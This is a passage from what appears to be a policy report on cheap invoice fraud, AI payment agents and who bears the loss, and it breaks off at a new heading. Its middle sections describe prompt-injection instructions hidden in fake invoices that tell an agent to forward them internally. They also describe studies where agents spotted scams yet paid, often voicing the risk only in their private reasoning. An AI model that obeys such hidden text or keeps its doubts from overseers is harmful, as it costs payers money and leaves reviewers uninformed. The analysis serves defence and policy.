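In general, if p₀ is the conversion rate without controls, the campaign stops paying when controls block more than

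1 − c/(p₀ × G)

of the frauds that would have succeeded. Stopping 99% is therefore enough if fewer than one attempt in 25,000 would have worked to begin with. In the earlier illustration, an email from a fake executive succeeded once in 50,000 attempts, so stopping 99% would make it unprofitable. Changed bank details succeeded once in 1,000. There, controls would have to stop 99.96%.

These figures are too favorable to the fraudster because they ignore the share that mules and launderers take. If the fraudster keeps $30,000 per payment and spends 5.4 cents per attempt, the campaign breaks even when one attempt in about 560,000 succeeds, and stopping 99% would make the campaign in the table unprofitable.

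A payer can hurt the fraudster more by reporting the account than by only refusing to pay, because deleting the email leaves the account open for the next victim. In the 99% row, one firm pays and 99 refuse. If each refusal led a bank to close a mule account that cost $1,000 to replace, the fraudster would lose $99,000, compared with a profit of $30,000. Any replacement cost above about $300 would wipe out the profit. Many of the 99 invoices may name the same account, which would mean fewer closures, but closing that account early would also block any payments still on their way to it.

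### Does the fraud move to firms without controls?

When each attempt takes hours of work, a fraudster has reason to avoid firms known to check invoices. When an attempt costs 2 cents, it is hardly worth finding out which firms check. In the example, a firm that stops 99% of frauds still pays once in a million attempts, which is above the break-even rate, so the fraudster emails it along with everyone else. Good controls then reduce a firm's losses but not the number of fake invoices it receives.

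Losses can still move to other firms if the fraudster is short of mule accounts. Suppose the accounts can take only 100 payments, and the fraudster needs a million attempts to reach that limit when no firm has controls. If half of the firms adopt controls that stop 99% of frauds, the fraudster needs 1.98 million attempts, which cost an extra $19,600. The accounts still receive 100 payments, so total losses don't change, but 99 of the payments now come from the unprotected half, up from 50.

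If the fraudster had plenty of mule accounts, one firm's controls would leave the unprotected firms no worse off, because the fraudster would already be emailing all of them and collecting every payment they made. The controls therefore harm neighbouring firms only when the fraudster is limited by accounts rather than by targets.

British evidence shows that fraudsters adapt, although it covers consumers and very small businesses rather than accounts departments. One payment company told Frontier Economics that after a change to its systems "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days". Some banks said scammers responded to tighter controls on large transfers by getting victims to split the money into several smaller ones. The average scam claim involved 1.7 payments over the period studied and 2 in July 2025.

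Some fraud may also have moved abroad. Frontier estimates that British consumers lost £21 million to scams paid into foreign accounts in 2023 and £60 million in 2025, while annual losses to scams paid into British accounts fell by about £73 million. It couldn't establish whether the same fraudsters had switched to foreign accounts. Even if the whole £39 million increase were displaced fraud, it would offset only about half of the domestic fall. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, but they partly overlap with the domestic figures, so adding them would count some losses twice.

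Frontier also found that the five banks whose customers had sent the largest share of their money to scammers, out of all payments, cut that share by 43–88%. Among the five banks with the lowest shares, the results ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Scammers may have moved on to customers of the banks that had been safest. But unusually high or low rates tend to move back towards the average anyway, and Frontier attributes the pattern to the worst banks having the most to gain from improving.

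### Hidden instructions for the payer's agent

Some payers now give part of this work to their own AI agents. According to Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money to the wrong place?*, agents can read invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare payments, and in some firms they can also send the money. An agent can do the matching without getting bored and can compare every invoice with every past one. However, it can also follow instructions in text that a clerk would not see.

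Prompt injection means putting instructions into material that an AI system will read, in the hope that it follows them. In October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security reported a campaign that hid such instructions in fake invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) says the emails billed firms for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company, offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, and mostly went to financial controllers. Each email appeared to come from the firm's own chief executive or co-founder and had an invented email thread below the message.

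A person reading the email saw an ordinary fake invoice, but an agent could also find an instruction to forward the email, with the invoice attached, to an address at the target's own firm. The agent didn't have to pay anyone itself. An invoice forwarded to accounts payable from the controller's mailbox looks as though the controller has already seen it, and invoice-processing software might pick it up automatically.

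Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some flagged it as a trick and recommended reporting the message. Trent mentions no firm that paid. The case shows that fraudsters have begun to write for agents, but not that the tactic works. Adding the text costs almost nothing per email, so it could be worth doing even if very few agents follow it.

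Other security companies have found the same method elsewhere. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. All three companies sell protection against such attacks.

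### Agents that notice the risk and pay anyway

A fraudster may not need hidden text if the visible page is enough to deceive the agent. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases, in 26 languages, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental or buying a television. The sites ran on the researchers' machines, and no real money moved. An agent counted as deceived if it completed the payment, handed over login details or took another final step the scam required.

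The researchers tested six models, four from their developers' faster and cheaper lines. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived on 11% of the sites and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%, and the other four fell in between. All six completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 honest sites, so the models that were deceived less often weren't just refusing everything.

Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for logins, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When a site told them to pay a private individual, they did so 22% of the time. This is the result closest to invoice fraud, and 22% is a very high success rate for low-yield fraud. At that rate, an attempt that costs 2 cents breaks even if each success brings in about 9 cents, provided that the fraudster can get the agent to the site.

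In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had named a specific risk first. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, read that the deposit wouldn't count towards the rent, and paid it. Agents that voiced a concern and paid anyway usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them.

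A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points across the three models tested, while completed tasks on honest sites fell by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. In 100 runs where two of the models could consult other websites for outside evidence, neither ever did. A firm can't assume that its agent will do the equivalent of a call-back unless somebody builds that step into the process.

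These rates may not carry over to accounts payable. The test used websites rather than invoices and had no human participants for comparison. The researchers made sure a warning sign appeared before the final step, adding one themselves on about half of the sites, so real scams could be harder to spot. But a firm's agent would have purchase orders and past invoices to check against, which the test agents lacked.

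Clerks may differ in which fake invoices they catch, but thousands of firms may use the same AI model. An invoice that fools that model may work at every firm that runs the model with similar instructions, and a fraudster can privately test the invoice on the model first. In *ScamWorld*, different models often detected the same problem but made opposite decisions, so a second agent built on a different model might be a more useful approver than another copy of the first.

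### Can other software catch the agent's mistakes?

A firm could use a separate program to monitor its agents' payments. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested such detectors on 20 kinds of fraud against agents that buy online services. They work for Gordon AI, which sells in this market. The test used artificial payments, with prices and failure rates taken from real ones. The detectors were set to flag at most about 10% of honest activity, and they flagged 6.5% of it.

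They did well on frauds that break a clear rule, flagging 90% of the cases where an agent exceeded its spending limit and at least 96% of those where it was charged twice. But they did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud, including one control that the researchers had designed to be undetectable.

Payee substitution, in which the money goes to the wrong account, was one of the eight. The detectors flagged 6% of these cases, about the same rate as for honest activity. They also missed nearly all sellers who gave their true identity but charged 15–70% more than the agreed price. Honest prices varied so much that catching these sellers would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases. With only about 30 cases of each kind, the individual rates are uncertain by up to 19 percentage points either way, but the detectors clearly missed a large share of some kinds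 of fraud.

Srivastava and Paul also argue that people can't review such payments individually. The median payment was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much. The $1 is an assumption, but even at 10 cents per review, running the detectors cost more than all the payments they protected.

This problem disappears with larger payments. The researchers calculate that the detectors break even at a median payment of about 5 cents, and that above 50 cents the cost of review hardly matters. A $1 review of a $50,000 invoice costs 0.002% of its value, so firms that let agents pay suppliers can afford to have a person check any payment large enough to cause a serious loss.

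### Limits that the agent cannot change

The simplest protection is to restrict what a deceived agent can do. A spending limit reduces G, the fraudster's gain from each success. If an agent can pay at most $500 to any one payee without a person's approval, a fraudster who fools only the agent needs one success in 25,000 attempts to break even, instead of one in 2.5 million. The limit has to cover the total over a period as well as each payment, because fraudsters can split a large sum. Srivastava and Paul's detectors caught only about half of the cases where payments had been split to stay under a limit.

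A list of approved payees works better against changed bank details. The agent can pay only accounts on the list and can't add to it, so even if a fake invoice convinces the agent, it can't pay the fraudster's account. The fraudster would first have to get that account added to the list, which again requires the payer to call the supplier on a known number. A list doesn't stop an approved supplier from overcharging, and it is inconvenient for an agent that has to buy from new sellers every day.

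The bank or the payment software has to enforce both restrictions. If they are only written in the agent's instructions, an email that makes the agent ignore its instructions also removes the restrictions. Trent recommends keeping payments, supplier records and changes of bank details under human control, and not letting an agent forward emails if it only needs to summarise them. Firms can also remove text that is invisible to people from a message before the agent reads it.

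Human sign-off is affordable if a firm reserves it for the riskiest payments. Suppose the firm receives 20,000 invoices a year and a person needs three minutes to review one. At $40 an hour, reviewing all of them costs $40,000 a year. Reviewing only those with new payees, changed accounts or large sums, say 10% of the total, costs $4,000.

The reviewer needs to see the original invoice and the agent's doubts, not just a summary that recommends payment. In *ScamWorld*, Wu and colleagues found 220 cases in which an agent named a specific risk and was still deceived. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its messages. A manager who read only the messages would have approved those payments without knowing about the agent's doubts.

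## Who bears the loss, and can the supplier of the agent be made to pay?

If a firm's checks fail and its bank can't recall the transfer, some honest party has to bear the loss. That could be the payer, the sending or receiving bank, or a company whose service the fraudster used. When the payer is a business, it usually bears the loss itself.

### Britain splits the bill between two banks

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to repay customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money through Faster Payments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20* (2024) puts this duty on the sending bank. Once the sending bank has weighed the evidence and accepted the claim, the receiving bank must pay half, even if it disagrees, according to the regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 2* (2024). Banks need not repay more than £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100.

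The rules protect individuals, small charities, and firms with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets. A factory with 80 employees that pays a fake invoice therefore can't use them to reclaim the money.

In the first 18 months, victims made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). These figures imply an average loss of about £1,190 per qualifying claim. The regulator found no sign that customers had become much less cautious, although critics had predicted that reimbursement would make people reckless. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care.

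Repaying the victim takes nothing from the fraudster. It affects fraud only by giving banks a reason to prevent it, especially the banks that hold mule accounts, which generally had not repaid victims before. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) quotes one bank as saying that without the policy it "wouldn't have been introducing major change on the mule side" while another big project was under way.

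Frontier found that annual losses fell by £73 million, or about 21%. Banks spent an estimated £44–56 million more a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance, which leaves the net benefit of £17–29 million quoted in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The extra costs equalled 60–77% of the saving, although Frontier considers its estimate conservative.

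The results are less encouraging for low-yield fraud. The monthly number of scam payments fell by 12% on average, but rose again in spring and summer 2025. Frontier Economics attributes the rise to scams that take smaller sums, such as fake purchases and advance fees. The £100 deduction may have contributed. If the bank makes it, a buyer who loses £60 on a delivery fee gets nothing back, and a mule account can take 50 such payments, or £3,000, without either bank paying a refund. Banks that had stayed out of an earlier voluntary scheme made the deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for those that had joined it.

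### Europe will refund one kind of impersonation

The European Union's new Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so they are very unlikely to take effect before autumn 2028.

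The compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) entitles consumers to a full refund if they send money to a fraudster posing as their own bank. This applies only if the fraudster used a channel that appears to be the bank's, such as its phone number, and the victim promptly tells the bank and the police. The bank can then refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. Someone who pays a fake builder or a fake relative has no such right, and neither does a business, even if the caller posed as its bank.

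Businesses get more protection from the rules on payee verification. If a bank fails to check the payee's name properly and a payment goes wrong as a result, the payer gets the money back, and the receiving bank covers the cost if the failure was its own. The rules don't help a firm whose clerk saw a warning and paid anyway. A name mismatch alone isn't enough reason for the bank to refuse the payment, so the clerk has to decide whether to go ahead, and the firm bears any loss.

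Victims have much stronger rights if the fraudster makes the payment. In a Polish case, a fake buyer on a sales platform led a woman to a copy of her bank's website, collected her login and took about €700. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) reports the judgment of 15 October that the bank had to refund her immediately, even though it thought she had been grossly negligent. The bank could try to recover the money from her afterwards. The new regulation would partly undo this by letting a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence take 15 business days to investigate and then refuse the refund.

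If the fake buyer had persuaded her to send the €700 herself, her bank would generally have owed her nothing. AI agents are good at conversation, so they could shift fraud towards payments that victims make themselves, which the law protects least.

The European Parliament also wanted online platforms to share the cost. Its *Payment services deal* quotes its chief negotiator, René Repasi, calling the agreement a win because platforms would sometimes have to reimburse banks. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* says a platform becomes liable to a bank that has to refund a fraud victim if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The law firm Freshfields says negotiators dropped broader liability for platforms and kept only the banks' right to reimbursement from companies that host illegal content.

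The value of the right may depend on the country, because a recital in the compromise text leaves banks' claims for damages to national law. The text also requires banks to notify hosts of fraudulent content. These terms suit fake shops and advertisements, but a fake invoice sent by email isn't published anywhere, so a host has nothing to take down. Email and phone companies must warn customers about new scams and set up channels for exchanging information with banks. An agent platform that only drafts the email fits none of these roles well.

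### American firms carry most of their own losses

American consumers can usually recover a payment that a thief made from their account, but federal law gives them little help with one they sent themselves. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs business transfers. It lets a receiving bank rely on the account number alone unless the bank actually knows that the name and number don't match.

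The Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) shows how much the word "actually" matters. In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York, got an email with new bank details for its steel supplier. The sender's domain ended in .net instead of .com, and the new account was at a small credit union in Virginia, although the supplier was in Ohio. Studco didn't call to check before sending $558,868.71 in four payments to the account, which belonged to a woman who thought she was working for estate agents. Nobody caught the fraudsters, and Studco had to pay its supplier again.

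For each payment, the credit union's software had produced a warning that the names didn't match. It produced hundreds or thousands of warnings a day, many for trivial reasons such as a missing initial, and nobody read them. A trial court ordered the credit union to repay Studco because reasonable procedures would have exposed the fraud. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision because no employee had known about the mismatches, and it didn't matter whether the credit union could have known.

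The court was right that people can't read every warning. At three minutes each and $40 an hour, reviewing 1,000 warnings a day would cost about $500,000 a year, nearly as much as Studco lost. But software can distinguish a missing initial from a payment meant for a steel company that arrives in a private individual's account. The rule gives the bank little reason to buy such software and some reason to leave warnings unread, since the bank can become liable if an employee reads one.

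Judge James Wynn thought somebody at the credit union might have known about the problem before the last payments arrived. Its compliance manager began investigating the account after two attempted transfers abroad set off a sanctions alert, and Studco later paid more than $150,000 into that account. Wynn still agreed that Studco should lose, because Studco could claim only from its own bank, which could then claim from the credit union.

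Nacha, which governs the automated transfers that Studco used, has since begun requiring banks and businesses to have procedures for spotting payments made under "false pretenses", a term that covers business email compromise. The duty has applied to participants of every size since 19 June 2026, according to ePayResources' *Payments Industry News*. Participants don't have to check payments before processing them, and the rules expressly leave liability under Article 4A unchanged.

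The rules could still shift part of the loss to the bank. If monitoring leads an employee to notice a mismatch after the first payment, the bank may have actual knowledge of it when the second arrives. In a case like Studco's, that would make the later payments easier to recover, though the first would still be lost.

| Who sent the money | Britain | EU, under the new regulation | United States |
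|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, to someone posing as their bank | Refund up to £85,000 | Full refund | Usually no right |
| Consumer, to a fake supplier | Refund up to £85,000 | Only if the name check failed | Usually no right |
| Firm with fewer than ten employees, to a fake supplier | Refund up to £85,000 | Only if the name check failed | Only if the bank knew of the mismatch |
| Larger firm, to a fake supplier | No right under these rules | Only if the name check failed | Only if the bank knew of the mismatch |

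A firm with 50 employees that paid the fake ServiceNow invoice would therefore probably bear the loss in all three places.

Sometimes the payer can shift part of the loss to the real supplier. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into the selling dealer's email and diverted $736,225 that the buying dealer owed for 20 vehicles. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back for a trial to decide which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud.

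### Why charge anyone but the fraudster?

Gatekeeper liability makes a third party pay for failing to block somebody else's wrongdoing. The economic case for it rests on the difficulty of making the wrongdoer pay. A fine deters only people whom the authorities can find and who have money to pay it, so doubling the fine does not deter a fraudster who is anonymous, abroad or broke.

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the conditions for holding a gatekeeper, a third party that can block wrongdoing, liable for failing to do so. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter the wrongdoing, and the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to act. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost, and to do so reliably even though the wrongdoer can look for another gatekeeper.

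Let L be the annual loss from fraud through a company's service, B the cost of a precaution, and r the share of L that the precaution prevents altogether. The precaution is worthwhile for society if

B < r × L

Fraud that moves to a competitor doesn't count towards r, which makes a large difference between one kind of company and another.

Banks are the best candidates to bear the loss. The money has to arrive in an account, and the bank that holds it has checked the account holder's identity and may see payments from several victims. Britain's rules also cover all the banks in the payment system, so a fraudster who moves to another British bank will face one with the same incentive to stop fraud. Fraudsters can still use foreign accounts and cryptocurrency to avoid these rules.

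A marketplace can see a seller's history and any complaints against them. If it holds the $35 delivery fee until the furniture arrives, the fraudster gets nothing. But it can only hold payments made through its own system, and a fraudster will ask for a transfer outside it. It seems reasonable to require the marketplace to refund buyers who are defrauded through its own system, and to tell buyers plainly that payments made outside it aren't protected.

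Email hosts have less power to stop this fraud. They can filter identical messages sent in bulk, but they can't tell whether a firm owes its supplier $50,000, and a message from a supplier's hijacked mailbox comes from the supplier's real account. Making hosts pay for every false invoice would hold them liable for frauds they couldn't have recognised. It makes more sense to require specific precautions, such as a second login step for business mailboxes.

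The case for liability is strongest for banks and weakest for agent platforms. An agent platform may see more of the plan than anyone else, including the research, drafts and replies, and may see it before anybody loses money. But it doesn't see the payment, and refusing to help stops the fraud only if the fraudster can't get the same help elsewhere. If another AI model costs about the same, the refusal adds almost nothing to the cost per attempt. In the earlier model of competing fraudsters, even an extra 20 cents per attempt reduced total losses by only 0.2%. When mule accounts are scarce, however, a bank that closes one prevents actual payments.

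### When the platform's customer is the fraudster

A victim of a false invoice might first sue the company whose agent wrote it for aiding and abetting the fraud. For such claims, American courts often turn to *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the books and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. An appeals court held her liable because she had knowingly given substantial help to a criminal business, even though she knew nothing about the killing.

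The Supreme Court applied that case in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google knew that Islamic State used their services and did too little about it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user, and failing to remove it was not conscious participation in the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court likewise found that gun makers did not aid trafficking merely by knowing that some dealers supplied criminals.

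An agent that researches a firm, writes to its clerk and answers questions does work more like the partner's bookkeeping than like hosting a post. But to be liable, the platform also has to know what it is helping with. It surely knows that some customers are fraudsters, but after *Taamneh* that general knowledge is unlikely to be enough. A platform that keeps serving an account after a bank has reported it with evidence is much more likely to be liable. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism law, and claims for aiding fraud usually arise under state law, but state courts generally require knowledge too.

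This creates the same bad incentive as in Studco's case, because a platform that investigates its customers learns things that a victim can use against it.

A victim can sue the supplier for negligence without showing that it knew about the fraud, by arguing that a careful supplier would have noticed. However, American courts seldom hold a company liable for purely financial losses that its carelessness causes to strangers. Someone hit by a badly maintained lorry can sue its owner for the injury, but a firm that loses $50,000 to a fraudulent email has suffered no injury or property damage.

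Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is probably a smaller obstacle. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and email and social media companies rely on it when users send fraudulent messages. But it doesn't protect a company from liability for information that the company is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating, and a model that invents a supplier's correspondence seems to do more than pass on the user's words. The company has a better argument if the fraudster wrote the text and the model only corrected the grammar. Even if Section 230 doesn't apply, the victim still needs a valid claim and would have to overcome *Taamneh* and the limits on negligence.

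The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't face all of these obstacles. It can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and courts have long accepted that a company breaks the law if it supplies others with the means to deceive. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court considered a website that let users create checks by typing in the account to draw on. The company did little to confirm that the account was theirs, and the site produced more than 150,000 checks for accounts that it later froze for fraud. The court held that the company had itself treated consumers unfairly, even though the fraudsters had chosen the accounts and the amounts.

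An agent platform also produces something on a stranger's instructions, but text has many more honest uses than a check drawn on an unverified account. The FTC has changed its mind about how much that difference matters. In 2024 it accused Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed product reviews from a few words, of supplying the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering its review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside because it no longer thought the complaint described a violation.

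Even a successful FTC case might not repay victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main shortcut to recovering money through the courts. The FTC can still seek money from companies that break one of its specific rules, such as the ban on impersonating businesses and government agencies that took effect in April 2024. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending that ban to companies that supply goods or services when they have reason to know that a customer will use them for impersonation. The April rule didn't include this extension, so it is easier to use against the impersonator than against the agent's supplier.

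### When an honest customer's agent pays the fraudster

The legal position is different if a firm uses an agent to pay its bills and the agent pays a false invoice. The firm is then both the platform's customer and the fraudster's victim. It can't easily argue to its bank that the payment was unauthorised, because it gave the agent the power to pay. If the money was meant for a real supplier, the firm still owes it.

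California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the platform if the firm sues it, and to the firm if the supplier sues for its money. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

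But AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation. The firm still has to show that the platform broke a contract or a legal duty and that this caused the loss, and the platform can still argue that the firm was careless too. The outcome will often depend on the contract, and software companies commonly limit what they owe to roughly what the customer paid them. A firm that pays $200 a month for an agent and loses $50,000 might recover $2,400, a year's fees.

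The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not reimburse a firm whose agent paid a false invoice, or a consumer whose shopping agent paid a fake shop. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for professional use, but not purely financial losses. It does count software as a product, and victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

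The economic case for making the platform pay is better when its customer is the victim than when its customer is the fraudster. The platform can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, and it can include the expected losses in its price. If its agent wrongly pays one invoice in 50,000 and the average invoice is $5,000, full refunds would cost 10 cents per invoice. The fraudster can't avoid the platform's duty to refund by switching to another model, because the victim chose the agent.

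Full refunds would also give the firm less reason to make call-backs or set spending limits. The platform could instead pay only if the firm had used the platform's limits and approved-payee lists, or the two could share the loss. A court might also consider whether the agent had identified the risk, since agents in the *ScamWorld* experiment often named a risk and paid anyway. If the platform's records show that its agent identified an account as suspicious and paid without telling anyone, the platform will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

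### Who pays for caution?

Making suppliers liable for their customers' fraud would also affect honest customers. A clerk chasing an overdue invoice and a fraudster posing as that clerk can ask a model for the same email. The difference is whether the debt exists, which the model has no way to check.

A platform that had to pay every victim would therefore refuse many honest people. Suppose it earns $10 a year from a typical customer and would have to repay $123,000, the average reported loss to business email compromise, if the customer was a fraudster. It would lose money on average on any customer with more than a one in 12,300 chance of causing such a loss. The platform would turn away thousands of honest people for every fraudster, because each refusal loses it only $10, even if the service is worth far more to the person refused. The refusals would probably fall most heavily on new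 businesses and on people from countries with a reputation for scams, including Nigeria.

Banks are also tempted to refuse customers, and some people told Frontier Economics that reimbursement could lead banks to drop riskier ones. Frontier found more friction in payments but no clear evidence of serious wider harm, though it covered only the first year. The EU's text is meant to prevent such refusals by requiring a receiving bank to send money back only when the evidence of fraud is strong, consistent and undisputed. A lower threshold would stop more fraud but would also freeze more honest people's money.

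Making platforms liable for fraud would also reduce their customers' privacy. To show that it had been careful, a platform would want to read customers' conversations and keep them for years. Those conversations include unpaid invoices, bank details and legal disputes, which a thief could use to target people with fake bills. Recording only what an agent sent and paid would reveal less, but would miss fraudsters who copy the agent's text into their own email.

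### Open-weight models leave no operator to sue

A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't use an agent platform. The developer released the model's weights but can't see the prompts or cut off access. Czybik and colleagues found that running a model privately costs about as much as using a commercial service.

Suing the developer would be even harder than suing a platform. The developer had no contact with the fraudster, and its licence probably disclaims responsibility. The EU's Product Liability Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A legislature could still make developers pay, but a developer that can't monitor its users or withdraw a model after they download it can avoid the risk only by not publishing. Honest users would then lose access to later models, while fraudsters would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

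Many people run open-weight models on rented computers, so the law can still reach the companies that rent them out. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. This would not affect models small enough to run on a fraudster's own machine. Somebody who sells a ready-made fraud agent knows what it is for and would struggle to avoid liability under *Halberstam*, but may be as difficult to find as the fraudster.

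Platform liability can still reduce fraud, but its effect is limited because fraudsters can switch to open-weight models. Not everyone who could switch had done so, since the scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed were still using ChatGPT. But the cost of switching is mostly fixed. If switching takes $5,000 of work and the fraudster then makes a million attempts, it adds half a cent to each. This cost will deter beginners more than large operations.

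### Strict liability, negligence or records?

Under strict liability, a platform pays for every fraud that customers commit with its agent, however careful the platform was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters on a platform take $5 million a year. Checking every customer's identity would cost $1.5 million and drive out the fraudsters responsible for $3 million of the losses. The platform would make the checks, because its total bill, including the checks, would fall from $5 million to $3.5 million.

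But if two thirds of the fraud that the platform drives out continues on other models, the checks prevent only $1 million of losses and cost $1.5 million. Strict liability rewards the platform for removing fraud from its own service, even if the fraud continues elsewhere. Holding every competitor to the same rule would improve the result, but open-weight models make that impossible.

Under a negligence rule, companies must take only reasonable care, which gives them more room to serve honest customers whose requests look odd. But they can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable. A safe harbour reduces that uncertainty by protecting a platform from liability if it takes certain steps, such as verifying customers who send messages in bulk and closing accounts after a credible report. The platform then has less reason to refuse a borderline customer, and it can look for fraud without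 increasing its liability, provided that it acts on what it finds. However, people defrauded through a compliant platform recover nothing from it, and fraudsters can change their methods faster than a regulator can revise the list of required steps.

Under either rule, the victim must know whom to sue, but the victim can't tell from a false invoice which model, if any, wrote it. The victim would have to trace the email to a sending account and from there to a platform, and the platform would need to have kept a record. Duties to keep records and verify customers are useful even where nobody can win damages, because they can help the police find the fraudster.

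A platform could verify the identities of only those customers whose agents message many strangers or make payments, and keep a limited log of those actions. Fraudsters could still buy identities, so verification wouldn't raise their costs much unless the platform also closed their accounts quickly.

The sensible starting point is therefore a duty to keep those records and to act on specific reports, with liability for platforms that ignore them. Platforms would have to respond to what they know, and the burden on ordinary customers would be small. Strict liability is easier to defend for an agent sold to pay a customer's bills, because the platform can cover the expected losses from its own agent's mistakes in the price it charges. It has no reliable way to estimate the losses from a stranger's dishonesty.

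## Can fraud be detected when attempts number in the millions?

An agent platform or a bank can act on a report of fraud only after someone has noticed it. Filters can flag fraud earlier, but nearly everything they examine is legitimate, so even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms.

### Nine right alarms in a hundred

Suppose an email host handles 10 million emails, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. Its filter catches 97.25% of the fraudulent emails and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. The filter then flags about 970 fraudulent emails and 10,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged emails are fraudulent.

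Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of all emails that are fraudulent. If the filter catches a share t of the fraudulent emails and flags a share f of the honest ones, the share of its alarms that are right (its precision) is

b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

When fraud is rare, half of a filter's alarms will be right only if the share of honest emails it flags is about as small as the share of all emails that are fraudulent. In this example, the filter could flag only about one honest email in 10,000.

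Cheap agents raise the base rate. The table keeps the total at 10 million emails and the filter unchanged.

| Fraudulent emails | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 | 10,000 | 9% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 9,700 | 10,000 | 49% | 275 |
| 100,000 | 97,000 | 9,900 | 91% | 2,750 |
| 1,000,000 | 972,500 | 9,000 | 99% | 27,500 |

As fraud attempts increase, each of a filter's alarms is more likely to be correct. But if the filter's error rates stay the same, the number of frauds that get through grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so users see a thousand times as many fake invoices when there are a thousand times as many attempts.

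The filter still makes fraud more expensive. If only 2.75% of the emails arrive, a fraudster who pays 2 cents per attempt pays 73 cents per email delivered. At $1,000 per success, the fraudster then needs one success in about 1,400 delivered emails to break even, instead of one in 50,000. That would make a lot of low-yield fraud unprofitable if the filter kept catching 97.25%. But a fraudster can open a mailbox with the same host, test emails on it, and send out only the versions that arrive.

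### What a second check adds

If a second, equally accurate check examines the 11,000 flagged emails, and its mistakes are independent of the filter's, it flags about 946 of the frauds and only ten honest emails. This means 99% of the emails it flags are fraudulent, but the number of missed frauds rises from 28 to 54.

Even a mediocre second check helps a lot. If it caught 80% of frauds and wrongly flagged 5% of honest emails, it would leave 778 true alarms and 500 false ones, so 61% of the alarms would be correct.

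Making the second check independent of the filter is difficult. An honest supplier that has just changed banks and needs the money urgently will look suspicious to any program that reads the email. If the second check repeats half of the filter's false alarms, about 5,000 remain and only 16% of the alarms are correct. Another language model reading the same text may add little. Checking the age of the receiving account or phoning the supplier adds more, because neither depends on the email's wording.

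### Eighteen honest emails

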